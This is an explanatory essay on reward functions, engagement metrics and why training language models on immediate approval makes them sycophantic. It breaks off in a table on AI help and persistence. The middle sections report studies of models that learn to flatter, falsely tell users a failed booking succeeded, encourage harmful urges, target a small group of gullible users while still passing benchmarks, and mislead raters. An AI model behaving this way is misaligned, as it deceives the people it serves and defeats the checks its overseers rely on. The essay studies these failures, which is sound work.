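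Velleman's example of the politician breaks this condition. If office and the lottery would be equally good for a man who had never struggled, but office is better for one who had, the struggle has created a difference that no choice of γ(t) allows. The solution is again to enlarge the state, this time to include what the man has worked for. Including his entire history would also work in principle, but Abel and colleagues warn that the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that a system would have difficulty learning from them.

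When a goal breaks one of the other four conditions, a larger state doesn't help. Chang's claim that German and the cello can be "on a par" without being equal conflicts with completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out incomparable goals. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), several reward functions together can characterise any set of policies that involve no random choices. An assistant could therefore keep separate scores for German and the cello, but somebody would still have to choose between them.

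Limits on averages conflict with independence. Suppose an assistant should teach as much German as possible without the learner losing more than two hours of sleep a week on average. A moderate plan teaches 4 units and takes one hour of sleep. An intensive plan teaches 10 units but takes four hours, which exceeds the limit, so the moderate plan is better. Suppose instead that each plan has an even chance of being replaced by a week off, with no teaching and no lost sleep. The intensive plan then averages 5 units and two hours, which is within the limit, while the moderate plan averages only 2 units. The intensive plan is now better, which violates independence, so no single reward function can express this goal exactly.

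These exceptions matter only if people's considered goals take these forms. Bowling and colleagues note that psychologists have found that human behaviour breaks the standard conditions in many ways, but they distinguish how people pursue their goals from the goals themselves.

### Long-run value in a one-step reward

Pitis proves that, for preferences that meet his conditions, every discount factor γ from 0 up to but not including 1 has a reward function whose best policy is the one those preferences favour. This includes γ = 0, where the system maximises only its next reward. A short horizon therefore need not do harm if the reward already accounts for long-run consequences.

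Reward shaping shows how to include slow-building goods in a reward function. Developers often add rewards to guide a system towards a distant goal, but careless additions can change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on an earlier paper of the same name, gives the example of a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, so it learned to ride in circles. An assistant that earned a point each time a learner mastered a word would have a similar flaw, because it could earn twenty points if she forgot and relearned one word twenty times.

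The original paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), offers a safe form of extra reward. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. If Φ is the number of words the learner knows, forgetting a word costs about as much as learning it earned. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains why this leaves the best policy alone. Added up over time with the usual discounts, the potentials of all the states in between cancel out. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state and is therefore the same for every policy. The final term fades to nothing if the process runs on indefinitely.

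Now let the potential be V(s), the total discounted reward that the best policy would collect from state s onwards. The reward becomes

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and the best action in any state has an expected score of exactly 0, while every worse action scores below 0. An agent that looks only one step ahead can simply take the action with the highest expected score.

In the skill model with γ = 0.99, practising every day is best, and V is about 1.34k + 32.4. Under the original reward, an evening of practice scores lower than an evening off, because it carries a penalty of 1 and brings no benefit that day. Under the new reward, practice scores 0 and an evening off scores −0.32.

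The same holds for RLHF. If contractors could rank replies by how well the learner would write months later, they would be estimating long-run value, and training on one reply at a time could produce a good teacher. But they have little basis for such an estimate.

### The difficulty of estimating V

With a long horizon, the choice of potential doesn't affect which policy is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that this holds even when the potential is wrong, although final states need a potential of zero in tasks that end. An agent that looks one step ahead can be misled by a wrong estimate of V, because that estimate is its only information about the future. In the skill model, an estimate that undervalued a unit of skill by a quarter would make the evening off look better.

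Calculating V exactly is also circular, because it requires the solution the system is looking for, as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out, so developers approximate it. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies a method that relies partly on a guess about long-run value and shortens the horizon to match. The method's loss comes from errors in the guess and from imperfect learning. Shortening the horizon makes learning easier but increases the damage a bad guess can do. An error that adds the same amount to every state's estimate does no harm, because only differences between states count.

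Those differences can be tiny. For a learner who has practised daily for years, V is about 300, and one missed evening lowers it by 0.32, or about 0.1 per cent. Mladenov and colleagues found that noise easily hides gaps like this. They ran a standard learning algorithm ten times on their Chocolate and Kale model with noise added to the satisfaction level. The estimated values of the two recommendations were almost indistinguishable at all but the highest satisfaction levels, and the resulting policies were extremely poor. One of their remedies is to make the system repeat each choice many times in a row so that the difference accumulates. Maystre and colleagues, who use learned estimates of long-run value to recommend podcasts at Spotify, compare the task to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects lifetime health.

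Discounting and missing history are formal obstacles that a developer can mostly remove with a suitable discount factor γ or a richer state. Parity and limits on averages are also formal obstacles, but they remain even with perfect data. For an assistant that teaches German, though, the harder problems are empirical. The developer has to find out how much the learner knows, how fast she forgets, and whether she will still be practising in March.

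The reward also includes b, the daily benefit of a unit of German to this woman. If b is 0.015 instead of 0.02, the same calculation gives a higher reward if she stops practising. A language test cannot measure b, so a developer would probably try to infer it from her choices.

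## Why does people's behaviour mislead a system about what they value?

To infer from the learner's choices how much she values German, a developer has to assume that she chooses what she values. Economists call this the revealed-preference assumption. If she skips her practice to watch videos, the developer concludes that she valued the videos more. Developers have decent reasons to trust choices over answers to questions. Milli and colleagues note that what people say may not predict what they do, and that the way a researcher asks can affect the answer. Companies also have far more records of behaviour than survey answers.

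*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips, and the host must decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or he may hope someone will move the bowl out of reach. If he had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could more safely assume he wanted more. Even a host who wants to please his guests can get this wrong, so people can regret the time they spend on a product even when the company behind it isn't greedy.

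### Plans that reverse overnight

Present bias is one reason why people do things they had decided against. A common formula for it, associated with the economist David Laibson, values a series of costs and benefits as

u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …)

where u₀ is what happens today, the other u's are what happens on later days, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks everything except today. (The full version also discounts each further day, which makes no difference here.)

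Let β be 0.6, and suppose that practising tomorrow evening will cost the learner 5 units of effort and bring her a benefit of 7 the day after. Today both lie in the future, so the plan is worth

0.6 × (−5 + 7) = 1.2

and she decides to practise. By tomorrow evening the effort is immediate and only the benefit shrinks:

−5 + 0.6 × 7 = −0.8

She watches videos instead, although she has learned nothing new about German or the videos.

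A developer who sees only what she does in the evening would conclude that practice is worth less than 5 to her, when it is worth 7. She practises only if the benefit is above 5/0.6, or about 8.3, so when it is between 5 and 8.3 she will plan to practise and then not do it. The developer would also underestimate b, the daily benefit of a unit of German. With β at 0.6 and a true b of 0.02, she behaves exactly like someone without present bias whose b is 0.012, so an assistant trained on her evenings would let her stop practising.

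With temptations, the preference reverses in the other direction, and a person does what she had planned not to do. A late film might be worth 4 to her that evening but make the next day worse by 5 through lost sleep. A day ahead, both effects are in the future, so she discounts both and values the film at 0.6 × (4 − 5) = −0.6. When the evening comes, she discounts only the lost sleep, so the film is worth 4 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 and she watches it.

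A person's plan may not always be a better guide to what she values than her later choice. When a woman plans to practise in the evening, she doesn't yet know how tired she will be. If she skips practice after a terrible day at work, she may be responding sensibly to new information. With present bias, she would abandon the plan without having learned anything new, and a single skipped evening doesn't show which happened.

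### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues turn the potato chips into a model of someone scrolling through a feed. She has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item in front of her, and a reflective self, which looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as her real ones. Four numbers describe her situation:

- **v** is the average value of an item to her reflective self.
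- **W** is what she could get from the same time elsewhere.
- **q**, the span, is the chance after each item that her reflective self still wants another.
- **p**, the pull, is the chance that an item hooks her impulsive self, so that she moves on to the next without deciding to. (The paper calls this "moreishness".)

A visit has two phases. At first her reflective self is getting something out of it. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each one gains her v − W. Then she has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook her. Until that happens she sees another p/(1 − p) items on average, which give her nothing and cost her W each. Adding the two phases gives

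expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Now set W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8, and let the company increase only the pull.

| Pull p | Session length (items) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0, because she no longer visits |

A company sees a user's sessions grow longer until she deletes its app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the only thing that varies is how strongly the app tempts her to keep using it, her sessions are longest exactly when the visit is worth nothing to her.

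Better content can produce the same figures. If the pull stays at 0 and the span rises from 0.8 to 8/9, perhaps because there are more videos on a subject she wants to learn about, her sessions again grow from 5 items to 9, but her utility rises from 5 to 9 instead of falling to 1. More detailed records of session length would not show which change had taken place. The span and the pull affect session length in the same way, so swapping their values would not change the proportions of long and short sessions, provided she still visited. The value v doesn't affect session length once she has decided to visit.

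Session length can mislead even when the user has perfect self-control. Suppose the pull is 0 and a company replaces short instructional videos with padded ones, raising the span to 0.9 and lowering the value per item to 1.3. Sessions double from 5 items to 10, but the user's utility drops from 5 to 3. By the paper's main theorem, if the feed with the longest sessions is worse for the user than the best available feed, it must have either more pull than the best feed or a longer span with less value per item.

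Pull is not always bad, because people often enjoy the things that grab them. If v were 2 + p instead of a constant 2, the best pull for her would be about 0.55, with sessions of 6.2 items and a utility of 6.5. Up to that point, longer sessions would be a good sign. But a company that maximised session length would keep increasing pull to about 0.90, where sessions last 14.5 items and her utility is back to 0.

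Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement works well when no content has much pull and all of it has about the same value. For example, if the pull never exceeds 0.05 and every feed's average value is within 0.05 of 2, a user whose ideal sessions last five items loses at most about 0.6 units out of roughly 5. How well maximising engagement works therefore depends on what kind of content a company has, which session lengths alone don't show.

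Other evidence can help. If sessions lengthen while fewer people open the app, the content probably has more pull. If many users leave as soon as a reminder suggests a break, then on reflection they had probably wanted to stop some time before. A company could also survey people after their visits, because in the model, as sessions get longer, satisfaction eventually falls if pull exceeds span and eventually rises if span exceeds pull.

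These results rest on strong assumptions. Every item is drawn afresh from the same mix, however long the user has been scrolling. She knows what a visit will be worth on average, so she quits as soon as that value falls below zero. A user who underestimated the pull would keep coming back past that point, and the company would have even less warning. The model also assumes that nothing the user watches changes her, so it leaves out habits.

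Users can try to correct the system themselves. In an example from *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), someone opens a music app at work wanting calm music, but his impulses determine how long he lets it autoplay. Suppose he listens to ten tracks on average after accepting a loud song and four after accepting a calm one. If he accepts whatever the app offers, loud songs bring the company more listening. For calm songs to bring more, he has to accept loud songs less than 40% as often as calm ones, so he must repeatedly turn down music he would have kept listening to.

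### How much use is unwanted?

The best estimate, which does take habits into account, comes from a field experiment in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. An app on their Android phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other.

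One group received $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use of the apps over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39% of what the control group used. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using these apps less for a while evidently makes people want them less. A company that treats use as evidence of preference is therefore partly measuring habits that its own product created.

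The other treatment let people set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. Most participants could not override a limit on the spot. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits into the final weeks of the experiment. Participants' use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

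This is hard to reconcile with the revealed-preference assumption, because someone who always chose what she valued would have no reason to pay for an obstacle. But setting a limit is also a choice, and people make it a day ahead, when they aren't facing the temptation. Behaviour can therefore show what people want on reflection, if a system considers commitment devices such as these limits as well as scrolling.

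People in the control group also misjudged themselves slightly, underestimating their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had reminded them of their recent use before asking for a prediction.

Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results and attributed 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. That is more than double the 22-minute reduction in the experiment, because in the model each day's excess use also strengthens the habit and so increases later use. The 48-minute estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds to prices and how quickly habits fade, so the 22-minute figure is more reliable. An ordinary settings menu might reduce use by less than 22 minutes, since the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal.

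If the model is right, people would have chosen about two-thirds of their use anyway. That share is an average, and people varied widely. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A feed that treated every long session as a lapse in self-control would be wrong about many of its users.

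Reducing use raised the paid group's overall well-being score by a modest 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average). Most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression, but the surveys covered at most six weeks of reduced use.

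Allcott and colleagues estimate that the unwanted use costs American social media users about $20 billion a year in total. By comparison, they cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in value beyond what they pay for it. People can use something too much and still be much better off with it. All the participants were adults. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos spread across the platforms, so the figures may be different now.

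The policy brief also offers a test for distinguishing addictive features from merely engaging ones, since both keep people on the platform for longer. A feature is engaging if users choosing in advance would want it, and addictive if they would rather not have it but use it anyway. By this test, autoplay might be engaging for a woman working through a German course but addictive for her at midnight.

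### What people say about their feeds

In their audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues compared the tweets its algorithm selected with the newest tweets from accounts each person followed. People deliberately choose whom to follow, so the comparison shows what engagement-based ranking adds to that choice.

Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets were considerably angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and by 0.75 among political tweets, and contained more hostility towards the other political side. People felt worse about that side after reading the algorithm's political tweets. The researchers had predicted that the algorithm would leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies test their feeds for whether users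 come back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

The slight overall preference is evidence that engagement partly tracks what people want, and it may do so better for some kinds of behaviour than for others. In a 2024 study of X, the closest thing to a recent follow-up, Epstein and colleagues collected people's feeds and recorded what they did over the next 24 hours. The values in posts that people liked or reposted matched their own fairly well, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the party and the action. The values in posts they replied to hardly matched their own, with average correlations of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. People often reply to a post because they object to it. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a feed which weights replies as heavily as X's does shows people more of what they argue with,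 which leads to more arguments. That explanation still needs a causal test, and the behavioural data came from only 149 people and 961 actions.

If so, part of the problem is which behaviour a company counts, and the company could do better without surveying anyone, for example by giving likes more weight than replies. But likes are still quick reactions, and most of the time people scroll without pressing anything.

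Asking people directly has its own problems, because when nothing limits their answers they can say yes to more kinds of post than they would ever read. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gives young adults a fixed budget of coins to divide among types of news, so they have to choose. They also browse a mock feed of eight posts, which the study uses to find people who engage with low-quality news but give that type one coin or none. Eight posts in a mock feed are limited evidence of anyone's habits.

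Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. From the twenty or so tweets each person had judged, they kept the ten that person most wanted to see. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, and they made people happier. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

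There may have been few civil tweets from the other side to keep, because there were only twenty tweets to choose from and half had been picked for engagement. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets removed much of the hostility without showing people more of their own side. Even so, the result doesn't fit the idea that people want balance on reflection and favour their own side only on impulse. Milli and colleagues think people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, a system that learned what people want on reflection would learn that preference too.

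## Why does training on immediate approval teach language models to please?

Rating a chatbot's answer means giving an opinion, which takes more thought than scrolling. But RLHF collects that opinion almost as quickly as a platform collects a click, when the rater has seen only the reply.

### What one comparison records

Suppose a contractor compares two replies to the German learner's request for help with her essay. Reply A is a finished essay, and reply B asks her to write a rough draft first. If he picks A, the developer records the request, the two replies and his choice, but not how she writes afterwards. Her own rating that night couldn't reflect her later writing either, because she wouldn't have done it yet.

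To turn such choices into scores, reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score of a reply. Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of 0.41 gives a 60% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. If enough contractors believed in practice and picked B, the reward model would score coaching highly, though they could only guess whether it would teach her German.

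### How a slight preference grows

Suppose the learner has written a draft and asks for the assistant's opinion. An honest reply points out that half the verbs are in the wrong place, and a flattering one tells her the draft reads beautifully. Raters pick the flattering reply 60% of the time, so the odds in its favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Before RLHF, the language model flatters her 30% of the time.

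RLHF then trains the model to raise its expected score minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for drifting from the starting model. If training finds the best balance between the two, it multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5^(1/λ).

| Penalty weight λ | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

With a weak penalty, the assistant flatters her nearly every time, although raters chose the honest reply in four comparisons out of ten.

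*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process in general. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result, the direction of the change depends on the covariance between agreement and the learned score in the starting model's replies. In the example, that covariance is

p(1 − p) × (average score of flattering replies − average score of honest ones)

where p is the share of flattering replies at the start. If raters preferred honest criticism, the difference would be negative and the same training would make flattery rarer. The covariance is also zero when p is zero, because training can't reinforce a kind of reply that the model never produces.

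### Sycophancy in ratings and in models

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), a well-known early study of whether real raters favour agreement, analysed existing human comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. It also tested five AI assistants and found sycophancy across them. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the tests covered answers that matched the user's views, gave way to a user's claims about facts or repeated a user's mistakes. An earlier study by Perez and colleagues had found that larger models repeated a user's preferred answer more often.

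Later tests cover more than opinions and facts. One measures how quickly a model changes its position under repeated pressure from a user, and another measures how far it validates users' preferred image of themselves. In a 2026 study of personal advice, also summarised in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Cheng and colleagues found that AI systems approved of users' actions more often than humans did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical.

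Newer models have improved on some of these measures. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more than two-thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor. Transluce, an outside non-profit laboratory, found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that OpenAI added a reward signal aimed at sycophancy when it trained GPT-5. The improvement suggests that developers can reduce a fault once they measure and penalise it.

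### Training on users' own ratings

Companies can also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what such training might do. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, let it talk to the simulated users again, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

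In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings for encouragement. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them, despite its earlier safety training.

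Few real users would reward that, so Williams and colleagues reran the second setting with only 2% of users rewarding it. These users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The trained model gave harmful encouragement to the 2% and behaved properly with everyone else. A model can get the highest score only by distinguishing between the two groups, because encouraging everyone would lose ratings from the 98% and encouraging no one would lose them from the 2%. The result held even when the background didn't mention gullibility.

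Standard tests would have missed most of this. Training often left scores on public sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks unchanged, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and instead learned to discourage users from travelling, which is harder to detect.

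All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose how they would react, so the experiment shows what training does when such users exist but not how many there are. Paid raters may be harder to exploit individually, because the model normally has no information about the person who will judge its reply. But Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people in which RLHF led models to mislead raters about factual and coding questions.

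### Ratings of conversations that weaken users' judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-protecting tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

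The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

The pattern partly changed when a conversation contained signs that harm had happened. Where users had adopted false beliefs, ratings were still above average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Where they had acted on the assistant's words or judgements, ratings were well below average. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant had written, then come back and told it things like "it wasn't me". The researchers often identified these cases partly by the users' regret, so low ratings are partly built into the result. Still, these users had seen a consequence before the conversation ended.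 The German learner would have to wait months to see hers, and she is unlikely to go back and change her rating then.

These ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and each applies to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer, rather than a short-term preference that people would later reject.

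They also tested a reward model of the kind developers use in training. They wrote 360 requests likely to draw out replies that take over a person's judgement, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select the best. The share of selected answers that took over the person's judgement changed little when the reward model had more answers to choose from, which optimises harder for its score. This reward model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it didn't share the raw thumbs-up ratings' bias towards such replies, but it didn't steer selection away from them either.

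### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in an update it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model flattered them absurdly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

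The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company explained that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

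OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the release. Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It had also run an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tested the model by hand, however, reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

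By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions as a temporary fix. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Satisfaction would still be the measure, but over a longer period. OpenAI promised more specific changes in its second account. It would add tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks, treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and sometimes let volunteers try an update first.

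Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, doubted that companies should train on thumbs-up ratings at all. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he called the practice risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### Return visits

OpenAI doesn't mention in either of its accounts how much it wanted people to come back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that by April 2025 the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure. Engineers had made many candidates for the update, and a version known internally as HH stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

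The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI gave more weight to HH's performance figures and released it. When the company withdrew HH, it went back to a version from late March, even though that version was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic.

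An A/B test of this kind selects for approval a second time. Training pushes each candidate model towards replies that people like, and the company then releases the candidate that people like most. Even if OpenAI had left thumbs-up ratings out of training, the test could still have favoured the most flattering candidate.

The pressure continued after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson told the reporters that the company tracks whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is partly true, but a learner might also return because she can no longer write an essay without help.

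### Harm that builds up between sessions

OpenAI's new tests address flattery, which a careful judge can often recognise in a single reply. Anderson and colleagues argue that other harms don't show up in any single reply or session. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant about a romantic interest who is slow to answer. Each time, the assistant tells her that he is probably busy. That may be a good answer once, but repeated for weeks it can keep her from admitting that he isn't interested. A rater who saw only one of these replies would have no reason to mark it down.

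Anderson and colleagues' argument applies to testing as well as training. Developers usually compare models on individual answers or short conversations. These tests measure how good an answer seems much better than they measure regret, hardened beliefs or growing reliance, which develop over many sessions. A model can therefore pass its tests even if each conversation leaves its users slightly worse off. Anderson and colleagues support this partly with press reports of people whose delusions grew over days or weeks of conversation. Those reports show that harm can build up, but they can't show how often it does or how much of it training causes.

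The essay is an even clearer case than the romance. An assistant that writes it for her hasn't flattered her or agreed with anything false, so it could write all twenty-six of her essays and still get a perfect score on every sycophancy test. Sycophancy is the best-measured result of training on immediate approval, but it is only part of what the ratings leave out.

### Imitation, business and warmth

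Language models may also learn to please from the human writing they are first trained on, because people flatter one another. Enrique Cortés-Rello, an AI specialist interviewed in Expansión's *¿La IA te dice lo que quieres oír* (2026), thinks models picked up the habit there, and sees no evidence that companies designed them to keep users hooked. Williams and colleagues accept that researchers don't know how much sycophancy comes from human text and how much from later training.

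The two explanations are compatible. In the formula above, human text helps to determine p, the share of flattering replies that the model starts with, and ratings determine whether that share grows. Imitation alone can't explain why Williams and colleagues' model became so much worse during their training, since the text it had learned from hadn't changed. The GPT-4o episode is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because OpenAI changed several things at once. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes modifying training so that agreement can't rise above its starting level, while keeping the model as close as possible to the one that ordinary training would produce. This addresses only the effect of ratings, so whatever flattery the model had already learned from people would remain.

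Business incentives also matter, largely through the same signals. They help explain why a company would collect thumbs-up ratings, track return visits and overrule its own testers. A company without these incentives could still produce a flattering model by accident if it trained on what raters liked. Even after fixing its reward model, a company would have to decide whether to release the more honest model when it lost the A/B test.

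Many users may want what they are getting. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested so strongly that it restored access for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. OpenAI withdrew the model in February 2026. A researcher who studied posts from the campaign to keep it found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of them. One man credited the model with talking him out of suicide. Treating all these people as victims of a bad reward signal would be presumptuous, and a developer who treated every high rating for kindness as an error would build a worse assistant.

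Training can easily produce warmth and sycophancy together, even though they are different. A paper in *Nature* in April 2026, listed in *Pander Score* (2026), reports that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A good teacher can be encouraging and still tell the learner that her verbs are in the wrong place. If the assistant praises her draft and leaves out the correction, her thumbs-up doesn't show whether she liked the kindness or the lack of correction.

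## Does help that speeds up work now weaken people's skills later?

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is how well they do later without help. Conditions that improve one can worsen the other. If someone learning German reads a list of thirty words repeatedly in one evening, she can probably recite it by bedtime. If she spreads the same time over two weeks and tests herself on each word, she will make more mistakes during practice but probably remember more of the list a month later. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call conditions like spacing and self-testing "desirable difficulties", because they slow practice down but improve retention. Difficulty helps only if the learner can overcome it, so a beginner with a page of Rilke and no dictionary will learn very little.

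An assistant that removes the difficulty may therefore improve performance but reduce learning. To find out whether it does, researchers have to test people without the assistant.

### School mathematics

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, their working paper, reports that about fifty classes at a school in Turkey each had four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

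The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. Some had just their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Teachers supplied GPT Tutor with the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

Students with only their books scored 28% on the practice problems. GPT Base raised practice scores by 14 percentage points and GPT Tutor by 36. On the exam that followed, the students who had practised with only their books scored 32%. The GPT Base classes scored about 5 points lower, a relative drop of 17%, and the GPT Tutor classes scored about the same as the book-only students.

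Bastani and colleagues think exam scores dropped mainly because students used GPT Base as a crutch. The students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" Its errors might also have misled them, since it got only 51% of the answers right when the researchers asked it for them. But the drop wasn't significantly larger for problems where it tended to make logical errors, which were most of its errors.

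GPT Tutor prevented the harm but didn't improve learning. Its students did more than twice as well in practice as the students with books, but no better on the exam. A company that judged the tutor by practice scores would have thought it a huge success. The experiment also can't show which part of the design mattered, because the tutor had both the correct solutions and an instruction to give hints.

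### Giving up sooner

People who are used to getting answers might also stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which reports three experiments of about 15 minutes each with a total of 1,222 people in the United States. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group could use GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the model had been given each problem and its solution. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups did three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as giving up because there was no penalty for wrong answers.

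| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
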